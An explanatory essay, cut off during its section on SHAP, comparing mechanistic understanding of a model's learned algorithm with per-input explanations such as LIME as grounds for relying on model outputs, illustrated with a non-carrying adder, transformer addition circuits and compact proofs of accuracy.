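# Understanding a model's learned algorithm versus explaining its single outputs as grounds for relying on it

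## Two kinds of understanding, and what relying on a model means

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. People who use such models to diagnose patients or grant loans have to decide whether to act on a model's output, often without being able to check it first. Two kinds of understanding could support that decision. Researchers can try to work out the algorithm the model has learned and find the inputs on which it gives right answers. Or they can explain a single output, for instance by showing which entries in a patient's record raised the model's score for a diagnosis. Some researchers want both, and others think neither is necessary if the model has a good test record. The disagreement matters most for inputs that nobody has checked, and there will always be some. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017)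 point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that, for complex tasks, nobody can list every scenario in which a system may fail.

### An adder that never carries

A machine could add two-digit numbers column by column without ever carrying. It writes the sum of the tens in full, but only the last digit of the sum of the units. For 23 + 45 it gives 68, which is right. For 27 + 45 it adds 7 and 5, writes the 2 of 12, drops the 1, and gives 62 instead of 72. The machine is right exactly when the units digits sum to 9 or less, which holds for 55 of the 100 possible pairs. For the other 45, its answer is always ten too low.

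If the machine acquired this procedure through training, the procedure is its *learned algorithm*. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, distinguish such learned structure from the architecture, the layers and connections that programmers fix before training. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also distinguishes the learned algorithm from the algorithm that does the training. A person could fully know the architecture and the training method and still not know whether the machine carries.

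The 55 pairs are the adder's *certified domain*, the set of inputs on which someone has shown that the adder uses the learned algorithm and that the algorithm is correct. Looking inside the machine can show what it computes, but showing that the result is a correct sum requires comparing it with arithmetic.

A *per-input explanation* is an account of why the model gave one particular output for one particular input. A common form is the *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. There are several ways of computing the score, and on 27 + 45 the choice makes all the difference:

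| Change to 27 + 45 | Adder that never carries | Correct adder |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62 | 72 |
| Raise the 7 to 8 | 63, up by 1 | 73, up by 1 |
| Raise the 2 to 3 | 72, up by 10 | 82, up by 10 |
| Set the 7 to 0 | 65, so the 7 contributed −3 | 65, so the 7 contributed +7 |

Raising the 5 or the 4 by one also has the same effect in both machines, so nudging digits gives the same explanation for the wrong answer as for the right one. That explanation has perfect *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, but it is no help here. Nudging does expose the fault on some sums that the faulty machine gets right. For example, the machine gives 69 for 24 + 45, but raising the 4 in 24 to 5 drops the output to 60.

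Setting the 7 to zero reveals the error better, because anyone who understands addition can see that a 7 shouldn't contribute −3 to a sum. A full trace of the run (7 + 5 = 12, write 2; 2 + 4 = 6, write 6) would also reveal it. Both methods require a reader who knows what the correct computation looks like, and the people who most need a model's help often don't.

Trying to understand the learned algorithm can go wrong just as badly. An engineer who opened up the adder but fed it only sums without a carry would see two columns, each adding correctly, and might conclude that the machine does ordinary addition. Ordinary addition and addition without carrying give the same answers on those inputs, so testing a thousand more of them would not help. The engineer would approve the adder for all inputs and be wrong about 45 pairs in 100.

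### Averages over many inputs

An explanation that covers many inputs at once may not solve this. The literature calls an explanation of a single decision "local" and one of the whole model "global", but it uses "global" loosely. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses the word to mean understanding a model's overall decision logic. Many methods labelled global do less than that. *Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a chapter of a handbook on interpreting models, defines them as methods that describe a model's average behaviour. For example, a partial dependence plot shows the expected output for each value of one feature while all the other features vary.

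That plot is misleading for the adder. If one units digit is fixed at 7 and the other runs from 0 to 9, the last digit of the output takes each value from 0 to 9 once, so it averages 4.5. The average is the same for any other fixed digit. The plot for a units digit is therefore a flat line, which suggests that the digit has no effect, although the two units digits together determine the last digit of every output. Average feature importance, which gives each digit one score for the whole data set, has a related weakness. A 7 contributes +7 when the other units digit is 2 and −3 when it is 5, and a single score can't show both.

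Kästner and Crook call an explanation "holistic" if it captures the entire functional structure of a trained model, and they give the partial dependence plot as an example of a global method that falls far short of this. The adder's user needs to know the *mechanism*, the internal parts and interactions that produce the behaviour. Such knowledge of the learned algorithm is *global mechanism understanding* when it holds across a stated set of inputs. The set can be as small as "two-digit numbers whose units sum to 9 or less", provided someone has established that the knowledge holds across it.

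### Trained networks that add

Real networks have learned adders with similar gaps. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and reported that it struggled with one rare case. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes this case as a carry that sets off another carry. The network reached 99% accuracy and got 45 + 46 right, but it gave 901 for 555 + 446, where the answer is 1001. The carry from the units turns the 9 in the tens column into a 10, which creates a second carry that the network missed.

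Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 small transformers on data with extra cascades of this sort, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The researchers found a better procedure inside the accurate models that handle addition. It sorts each column into "carries" (a sum of 10 or more), "does not carry" (8 or less) and "undecided" (exactly 9), then uses the columns to the right of each undecided one to settle whether it carries.

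The evidence for this came partly from a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one task, and from *ablation*, removing or neutralising components to see how the output changes. In a five-digit model, the researchers kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the activity of the rest with its average. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 randomly chosen components. Under a harsher form of ablation, the circuit retained only 62%, so it probably leaves out part of what the model uses.

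A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a specific piece of information from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) used probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two fairly small language models that write the answer to a sum from left to right and so must predict carries before computing the columns that produce them. While the models were producing the first digit of a three-digit answer, probes could read that digit accurately but got the last digit right less than 24% of the time. The researchers inferred that the models use only the next column to predict a carry, and have to guess the carry when that column sums to 9.

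Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this hypothesis predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit. Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But the calculation treats all nineteen possible column sums as equally common. A sum of 9 is the most common, arising from 10 of the 100 digit pairs, and allowing for that lowers the prediction to about 95%, so the fit to Gemma is less impressive than it looks. Better evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums that the researchers built to separate the cases. Both models did well where one column determined the carry and struggled where the middle digits summed to 9, even in sums like 256 + 142 that involve no carry.

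A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier work that detected carries with probes on these grounds. Its more serious criticism is that most studies of addition circuits in language models do not consider sums with carries at all, which is the same mistake the engineer who certified the adder made. The paper therefore casts doubt on whether the circuits found so far are the ones the models use.

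### Relying on a prediction and relying on a model

To *rely* on a model is to act on its output without independently checking that it is right. Reliance is a matter of conduct, so a nervous user who acts on the output unchecked is still relying on it. Experimenters often measure reliance by asking people for an answer before and after they see the model's, then counting how many switch or measuring how far they move towards the model's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that the first answer is needed because counting acceptances alone would include everyone who already agreed with the model.

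None of this shows whether the reliance was wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is then the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well, but by this definition they are only complying, not relying on it appropriately.

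In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the feature-attribution method LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. They accept that one explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, and they propose showing users a varied selection of explanations. The adder should not be trusted as a general adding machine, but a shopkeeper who knows how it works can safely trust its answer of 68 for 23 + 45.

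The shopkeeper has more than an accuracy figure. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that people handing control to a model may care about which examples it gets right as well as how often it is right. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, develop this into an account on which trust in a model's correctness means that the patterns separating its correct cases from its incorrect ones are available to the user. They imagine a classifier that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than a coin. An explanation then reveals that it does better on some types of case than on others. Its accuracy is unchanged, but a user can now trust it on the types it does better on. Similarly, the adder is little better than a coin, at 55% on random units digits, but a person who looks at the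 units first can depend on it completely.

Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust is *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose a user accepts a model's wrong answer of 62 for 27 + 45 because changing each digit moved the output by the expected amount. A correct adder's output would have moved by the same amounts, so the user would have trusted it just as much. The user's trust in the faulty model was therefore unwarranted.

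Their account does not require knowing the algorithm. Someone who thought to sort the adder's test results by units digit would see its pattern just as well. It is harder to tell whether a pattern found in the cases already examined, by whatever method, holds for the next one.

### Inputs nobody has checked

A *novel input* is one that was not in the training data and that no one has tested or studied. The term covers very different situations. Lipton discusses new examples from the same source as the training data, unfamiliar conditions, and settings in which someone is working against the model.

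The mildest kind is a new case under a familiar rule. Perhaps nobody has tried 31 + 26 on the adder, but its units digits sum to 7 and it is in the certified domain. We only need to confirm that the adder treats it like the other cases. An ordinary test score is also informative here, since the new case resembles the tested ones.

Relying on the model is riskier for cases outside the range studied. Examples are 27 + 45 for the engineer who looked only at sums without a carry, and 123 + 456 for anyone who looked only at two-digit numbers. Such a case may use a part of the algorithm that nobody has seen, or break a regularity on which the algorithm depended. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients if they also had asthma. The records supported this prediction because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the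 model to decide who needed aggressive treatment would have withheld from these patients the treatment that made the prediction true.

People can also choose cases that make a model fail. Applicants for credit can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. A customer who knew that a shop's till never carried could buy one item at 19 and another at 11, and pay 20. The 55% figure would not protect the shopkeeper, because it applies only to random digits and the customer chose these prices deliberately. Knowing the algorithm would help the shopkeeper identify exactly which bills to add again by hand, but the same knowledge enabled the customer to exploit the till.

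## The case for understanding the learned algorithm

A shopkeeper who knows that the adder never carries can rely on it for an untried sum such as 31 + 26. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Whenever the units digits sum to 9 or less, the machine's output comes from adding each column separately.
2. Adding each column separately is correct for all such sums.
3. In 31 + 26, the units digits sum to 7.

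It follows that the machine's answer, 57, is right. The same argument works for any model. If its outputs across a domain come from algorithm A, A is correct on that domain, and a new input lies in the domain, then the output for that input is right. A test score can't establish that a particular output is right. Someone who saw another machine get 990 of 1,000 random sums right would expect it to get about 99% of further random sums right, but wouldn't know whether 31 + 26 was one of the exceptions.

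The conclusion is only as secure as the premises, and they need evidence about three different things: the model, the task and the input.

### What the argument needs

The claim that a particular algorithm produces a model's outputs has to hold for inputs that nobody has run. People can know whether it does because a trained model's weights stay the same from one input to the next. Suppose an engineer inspects a model trained to add and finds no connection from the units column to the tens column. The engineer then knows that the model cannot carry from units to tens on any sum, which a thousand test sums could not have established.

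Trained networks usually have connections between most of their parts, even if many are weak, so researchers have to show that nothing outside the proposed algorithm affects the answer anywhere in the domain. Training also may not produce a single algorithm for the whole domain. Researchers have studied this question in Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. In language models, mechanisms found on one set of prompts have sometimes failed to explain the model's behavior on another.

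We can check the adder's algorithm against the rules of arithmetic, but medicine often has no such independent standard. The pneumonia model's weights, for example, would not show that patients with asthma did well because of their treatment. For tasks like this, even someone who understands the model needs clinical studies or test data to show that its algorithm is correct.

The user also has to recognise that the new input belongs to the domain, without already knowing the right answer. "Sums whose units digits add up to 9 or less" can be checked at a glance, whereas applying "sums that the machine gets right" means doing the sum. Photographs and sentences rarely fall into such neat classes, so some researchers want to check each new input's domain by monitoring the model's internal activity while it runs.

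A narrower domain makes it easier to identify the algorithm and show that it is correct, but covers fewer of the inputs the model receives in practice.

### Labelled apples and hand-built curves

Kästner and Crook argue that people can anticipate how a model will behave on new inputs only if they understand its functional organisation, in effect its whole mechanism. They accept that developers should test a system rigorously before using it where mistakes have serious consequences, but testing can't cover every input. They think explanations of single outputs don't make up for this, because no collection of them explains how the model's parts interact.

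Their first example is CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that no one could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing. A feature attribution might highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP's classification depended on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict that written labels will cause CLIP to misclassify other objects too.

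This is good evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can carry over to untested inputs, but here that knowledge serves as a warning not to rely on CLIP when there is writing in the picture. Showing that CLIP is right about apples without labels would take a much fuller account of how it recognises fruit. The word "only" is also too strong, because a tester who happened to think of labelling fruit would have found the fault without examining the model's internals. Knowing about the neurons gives people a reason to think of that test and to expect the same fault with labels nobody has tried.

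Supporters of understanding the learned algorithm mainly cite a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. A group of researchers around Chris Olah, who published in the online journal Distill, found the circuit, which spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. To find it, they generated images that strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to, and followed the connections back towards the input. Early neurons detect simple edge-like patterns. Later ones combine these into short lines, then into longer lines and rough curves, and finally into curves.

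A rival explanation was that the neurons had learned to recognise a limited set of curved objects instead of curves in general. The researchers tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that the response did not depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in. One of the researchers then rebuilt the circuit without any training, setting the weights by hand according to the proposed algorithm. The hand-built network and the original responded very similarly to the same images. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed.

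The reconstruction is strong evidence that the researchers had identified the algorithm, since a wrong or incomplete one would be unlikely to reproduce the circuit's behaviour. But "very similarly" allows for differences, and the comparison covered only the images the researchers used. The reconstruction also concerns an early stage of the classifier. Checking whether InceptionV1 has labelled a photograph correctly requires knowing what the later layers do with the curves.

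Kästner and Crook expect two practical objections. One is that large models, such as GPT-3 with its 175 billion parameters, are hopelessly complex. They reply that researchers don't need to examine each parameter. The same pattern can recur many times, as in InceptionV1, where many neurons detect the same shape at different angles. Researchers may also be able to automate parts of the search, and a fairly abstract description may be enough for some purposes.

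The other objection is that this research is too slow and expensive to keep up with new models. Kästner and Crook answer that the expense may be justified where people could not otherwise use a system safely. They also see some benefit in the delay, because a demanding requirement would give political institutions time to react. They add that the cost per model may fall, since what researchers learn about one language model may well apply to others. But an account borrowed from one model is only a hypothesis about another until someone checks it there. Researchers have used very small networks to test whether findings transfer in this way.

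### Proving that a network finds the largest number

An account of a learned algorithm usually consists of a diagram, a few paragraphs and some ablations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard, that researchers who understand a model should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than running it on every input.

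"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests its method on small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, which allows 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. The 151 models in this experiment, trained from different random starting points, got an average of 99.92% of all sequences right. The paper also tests the method on another 604 models with various values of K.

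The models have one attention head, a component that gathers information from the positions in the input and gives some of them more weight than others. The weight grows with the size of the number, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. For the sequence 20, 19, 5, 3, the head would give about 77% of its weight to 20, 23% to 19 and almost nothing to the rest. The head then copies what it has gathered to the output, where 20 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

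A known weakness of the account is that copying works reliably only for numbers above about 6. Only about one sequence in 7,000 is made up entirely of smaller numbers, so this lowers overall accuracy only slightly.

To turn the account into a proof, the researchers wrote a calculation C that takes a model's weights and returns a number. They proved mathematically that, for every model M of this type,

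C(M) ≤ the true accuracy of M.

Running C on a particular model therefore gives a lower bound, an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. The bound holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the model, though it will then be low. The engineer who looked at the adder only on sums without a carry had no such guarantee.

The most obvious choice for C runs the model on all 16,777,216 sequences and counts the right answers. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. It is practical here only because the task is so small. Gross and colleagues chose K = 4 because it was the longest sequence length for which brute force was feasible.

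A proof that needs less computation uses the fact that the model works by weighting and copying. For example, the researchers proved that the model must get the sequence 12, 40, 7, 20 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, such as 12, 40, 12, 20 and 7, 40, 7, 20. These simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The head's output is a weighted average of the individual numbers' contributions, so roughly speaking, if neither the 12s nor the 7s alone can change the answer from 40, a mixture of them can't either. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of largest, last and other number, each with a few variants. The researchers assumed the least favourable order for each and computed the model's internal tables once instead of running the whole model every time. They call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the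 cube of the range of numbers.

Even shorter proofs avoid checking all these combinations. Numbers well below the largest get very little weight, so the researchers grouped them and assumed that each group contributed whatever would do the most harm. If the model still gave the right answer, they had proved it correct for every sequence in the group, and if not, they counted all of those sequences as errors.

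Assuming the worst separately for each part of the model can be needlessly harsh. Suppose one part depends on the numbers x and y and another on y and z. A proof that finds the worst case for each part may use one value of y in the first and a different value in the second, although a real sequence has only one y. If the second part depends mainly on y, a better method is to take its average over z, add that to the first part, and find the worst case for the leftover separately. This correction doubled the guaranteed accuracy at about the same cost:

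| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models | Sequences without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 13,000, all real errors |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 790,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with the correction | 2 million | 70.2% | 5.0 million |
| Sub-cubic, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% | 10.9 million |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. How much weaker depended partly on how well the simplified account matched the model. For example, several strategies assume that attention depends on size alone. Among proofs of the same type, bounds were higher for models that came closer to fitting this assumption.

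The proofs also support Kästner and Crook's hope that an account of one model can transfer to others. The researchers worked out the mechanism by studying one model, then confirmed that the same description fitted all 151, though these models shared an architecture and a very simple task.

### How small errors ruin a proof

Any simplified account leaves something out. In these models, one pattern, based on size, dominates the table that determines attention. It is about 620 times as large as the next strongest pattern, so simplifying the finished table does little harm. But the table is a product of several matrices, and Gross and colleagues found that simplifying each matrix first made the resulting guarantee worthless. The real errors remained small, but the proof had to allow for all of them combining in the worst way, which made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger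 than the error itself.

The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds a new error of 0.01. The limit on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, and 10.23 after ten. In a real network most of the errors might cancel out, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could understand. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about what typically happens, which would give up the certainty that made a proof attractive.

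### What a guarantee of 95% tells a user

A bound of 95.3% on its own proves that the model answers correctly on at least that share of sequences, but it doesn't identify which ones. A person with a new sequence can't tell whether it is among them, so they can't complete the argument for relying on the answer. Knowing the bound is much like knowing a test score, except that the bound is certain.

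The figure also depends on every sequence being equally likely. Gross and colleagues say that the method extends easily to other distributions, but someone would have to specify the distribution first. If someone could choose sequences to cause mistakes, as the customer did with the shop's till, the average would offer no protection.

The calculation behind the bound goes through cases, and a user could keep a record of the proven ones. To check the model's answer to 12, 40, 7, 20, the user would look up the simpler sequences related to it. If they all passed, the answer is certainly right. The proven cases would then be a certified domain in the full sense, with a test for membership that doesn't require knowing the answer. The user would have to check outputs for sequences outside the domain in some other way, although most of them would also be right. On average, the cubic proof leaves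 about 790,000 sequences uncertified, and the model gets only about 13,000 of them wrong.

Certainty about these answers comes from the proof, and a brute-force proof, which checks every input, requires no understanding of the mechanism. But brute force is impossible for almost every useful model. Understanding the mechanism matters because it lets researchers prove something about inputs that nobody has run.

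### From toy tasks towards language models

The first extensions were still to small mathematical tasks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that receive two ways of rearranging five objects and must output the result of combining them. There are 120 possible rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had reverse-engineered such networks and proposed different algorithms, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful accuracy guarantee from either proposal. They then found structure that both teams had overlooked. Using their own account, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models they trained, in a third of the time brute force takes.

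So a proof can show that a plausible explanation is incomplete, which is useful when two plausible explanations conflict. The result gives less support to the idea that an account of one model will apply to others. The best available account gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of the networks, even though they all had the same architecture and task. A weak bound could mean that a network uses a different algorithm or that the proof was too pessimistic.

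Gross and colleagues had left out the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a component of nearly all language models that transforms the information at each position after attention has gathered it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP in networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but had checked how it turns one into the other only by trying every input.

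Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles add up to roughly

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π, c is a candidate answer, k is one of a few frequencies that the network has learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The gap between the rectangles and the true integral has a limit that anyone can calculate from the weights. That gave the researchers a meaningful bound on the MLP's output for all inputs without running them, in time proportional to the number of weights.

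By 2025 the method still had not reached large models. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four approaches to explaining networks and rated compact proofs highly, partly because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi had worked on the proofs for group operations, so the rating is partly an insider's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

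One obstacle is that people have had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate the work with a *crosscoder*, an auxiliary network that describes a model's activations at many layers in terms of a single list of features. The proof would follow the error through the model layer by layer. If εₗ is the limit on the error after layer l, then

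εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + τₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can amplify an existing error and τₗ is the new error that arises because the list of features doesn't fully describe what the layer does. This is the calculation that turned 0.01 into 10.23.

The researchers tried the idea on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They proved an informative bound for a single MLP layer, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous, partly because features interact inside neurons. They trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in one dominant feature. When only that feature was kept at each neuron, one such crosscoder retained 63% of its performance in the layer they examined, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This reduces the error from interactions but is far from eliminating it. The proposed proofs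 also cover only the model's performance on its training data, so even a successful proof would need a further argument to justify relying on the model for novel inputs.

Two papers from September 2026 get formal results for pretrained language models by proving much less. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask how far researchers can trust the auxiliary networks they use to identify a model's features. They studied sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activations at one layer from a short list of active features, and transcoders, which imitate an MLP in a similar way. Replacing one word of a sentence with a synonym often changed the list. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the 20 strongest features before and after the change overlapped by an average of at most 0.37, where 1 would mean identical lists. Some of this instability comes from the model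 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of these small edits.

Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on the difference between the model and its substitute, for all the synonym versions of a sentence at once. The difference grew in GPT-2's later layers. Direct searches for bad cases also found growing differences, so the proof technique did not cause the growth. Retraining one substitute with verification in mind cut the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording. These results apply to one layer at a time, because the verification software can't yet handle a whole model.

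In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. Earlier research had identified both heads as detectors of repeated words. They used 60 sentences with a repeated name to test whether each head's main target would stay the same if every number representing the input words shifted slightly. For shifts of up to 0.0005, they could certify that the target would stay the same on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other, even though both heads had the same label.

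The certified neighbourhoods are so small that a sentence's neighbourhood contains no other sentence. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest replacement word. The certificate shows that an observed attention pattern persists under these small numerical changes. It doesn't show that the pattern holds for a new prompt or that the model's output is correct.

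Nobody has yet used an understanding of a language model's algorithm to prove that the model answers correctly across a useful set of novel inputs. The 2024 proofs cover every input to a task, but only for networks that a short program could replace. The 2026 results are about pretrained language models, though they explain only fragments of the models' computation.

### Can a large network have a short explanation?

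This gap may never close. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that the aim is probably mistaken. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the commentary argues, a far smaller model could probably have done the job. It cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who remarked that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contained a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

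The commentary's more troubling point is that a large part of a model's complexity may exist to handle unusual cases that no simple rule covers. An explanation that omits these cases to save space does not cover the inputs on which failures are most likely and most dangerous. The commentary recommends studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following individual molecules.

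A model with a short explanation need not be small. The networks that find the largest of four numbers have about 8,300 weights each, yet one sentence can describe what they do and one line of code could replace them. Training produces a network that works, but not necessarily the simplest one. Kästner and Crook welcome the possibility of rebuilding opaque systems more transparently once researchers understand them. Hinton's remark is harder to answer, because a pedestrian in a photograph has no simple definition like that of the largest of four numbers. Success on the number task is therefore poor evidence about the pedestrian task.

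Relying on a model also doesn't require an explanation that fits in a paragraph. A compact proof has to take less computation than running the model on every input, and a computer can check it, so no person has to follow every step. The cubic proof takes 34 million operations, which is too many to follow by hand but about four million times less work than brute force.

An explanation of the learned algorithm only has to cover the domain in which someone relies on the model. Kästner and Crook similarly say that researchers can benefit without explaining a model exhaustively. The shopkeeper can rely on the adder for sums that need no carry without knowing how it handles the others. A partial account can likewise certify part of what a large network does, with the unusual cases left to people or other checks. The cubic proof already works this way, since its guarantee covers only some sequences.

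This answers the objection that understanding must be complete to be useful, but only if the understood part can be separated from the rest. In the adder, checking the units digits is enough to separate them. In a large network, the components that researchers haven't explained still run on every input, so someone has to show that they don't change the answer within the supposedly certified part. Compact proofs do this by assuming the worst case for whatever remains unexplained, and in deeper networks that assumption has so far eliminated the guarantee.

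## The case for explaining each prediction

A user acts on one output at a time. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for flu needs to know whether that patient's diagnosis is sound, not how the model would diagnose everyone else. Nobody has a full account of any large model, so people who favour per-input explanations think the useful question is what produced the output the user is relying on.

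Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, argue that a complex model is hard to explain briefly as a whole, but that "zooming in" on one prediction makes this feasible. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, make the same point by comparison with linear models. A linear model multiplies each feature by the same number for every input, so one list of numbers describes the whole model. A complex model has no such list, but its behaviour around a single input may still be simple.

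A model's behaviour on a single input can differ from its general pattern. In their paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature with great influence overall may have none in a particular case, and vice versa. A large model may even use different mechanisms on different inputs, so an accurate account of its usual mechanism could fail to apply to the prediction in question. Some researchers who study the internals of language models accept this and trace the circuit behind one prompt at a time.

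Different people also want different explanations. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, suggest that a regulator may want to understand a model's behaviour over all its inputs, while a layperson may want the reason for a prediction about their own case. A lender may owe that reason to an applicant it has refused. But the applicant isn't deciding whether to rely on the model, so this argument for giving explanations doesn't by itself justify relying on the predictions they explain.

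The argument for reliance is that the method shows why the model made a prediction, and the user can judge whether the reasons are good. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation shows that sneezing and a headache raised the score while the absence of fatigue lowered it. A doctor knows enough medicine to judge whether these are good reasons to predict flu.

### How LIME explains one prediction

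LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it uses only the model's outputs, so it works in the same way on any model. To explain the classification of a text, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
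3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a simple linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present. Errors on copies with a high weight count for more.
5. It reports the coefficients of the linear model as the words' scores.

For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

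ξ(x) = argmin L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), taken over all g in G.

Here f is the model and G is a set of simple models, usually linear ones. The term L measures how badly a candidate g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g with the smallest total. The error is

L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words the copy keeps, and D is its distance from the original. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as the distance grows, and σ sets how fast. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any g that uses more than K words, so the user never has to read more than K scores.

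Consider a two-word film review, "not bad", and a classifier that outputs the probability that a review is positive. With only two words we can list every possible copy. Let each deletion halve the weight:

| Text | Classifier's output | Weight | Output of the best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.4 | ½ | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | ½ | 0.3 |
| (no words) | 0.5 | ¼ | 0.1 |

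The best fit starts at 0.1 and adds 0.5 if "not" is present and 0.2 if "bad" is present, so LIME would report +0.5 and +0.2. The fit misses the classifier's output for the review itself by 0.1, because each word's effect depends on whether the other is present, and separate scores can't represent that. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the error on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

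The parts an explanation can select from also limit what it can show. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the colour is a property of the whole picture.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The main alternative to LIME's scores comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to features in a method they call SHAP. The calculation starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders:

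φᵢ = (1/M!) · Σ [f(features before i, and i) − f(features before i)],

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over all M! orders.

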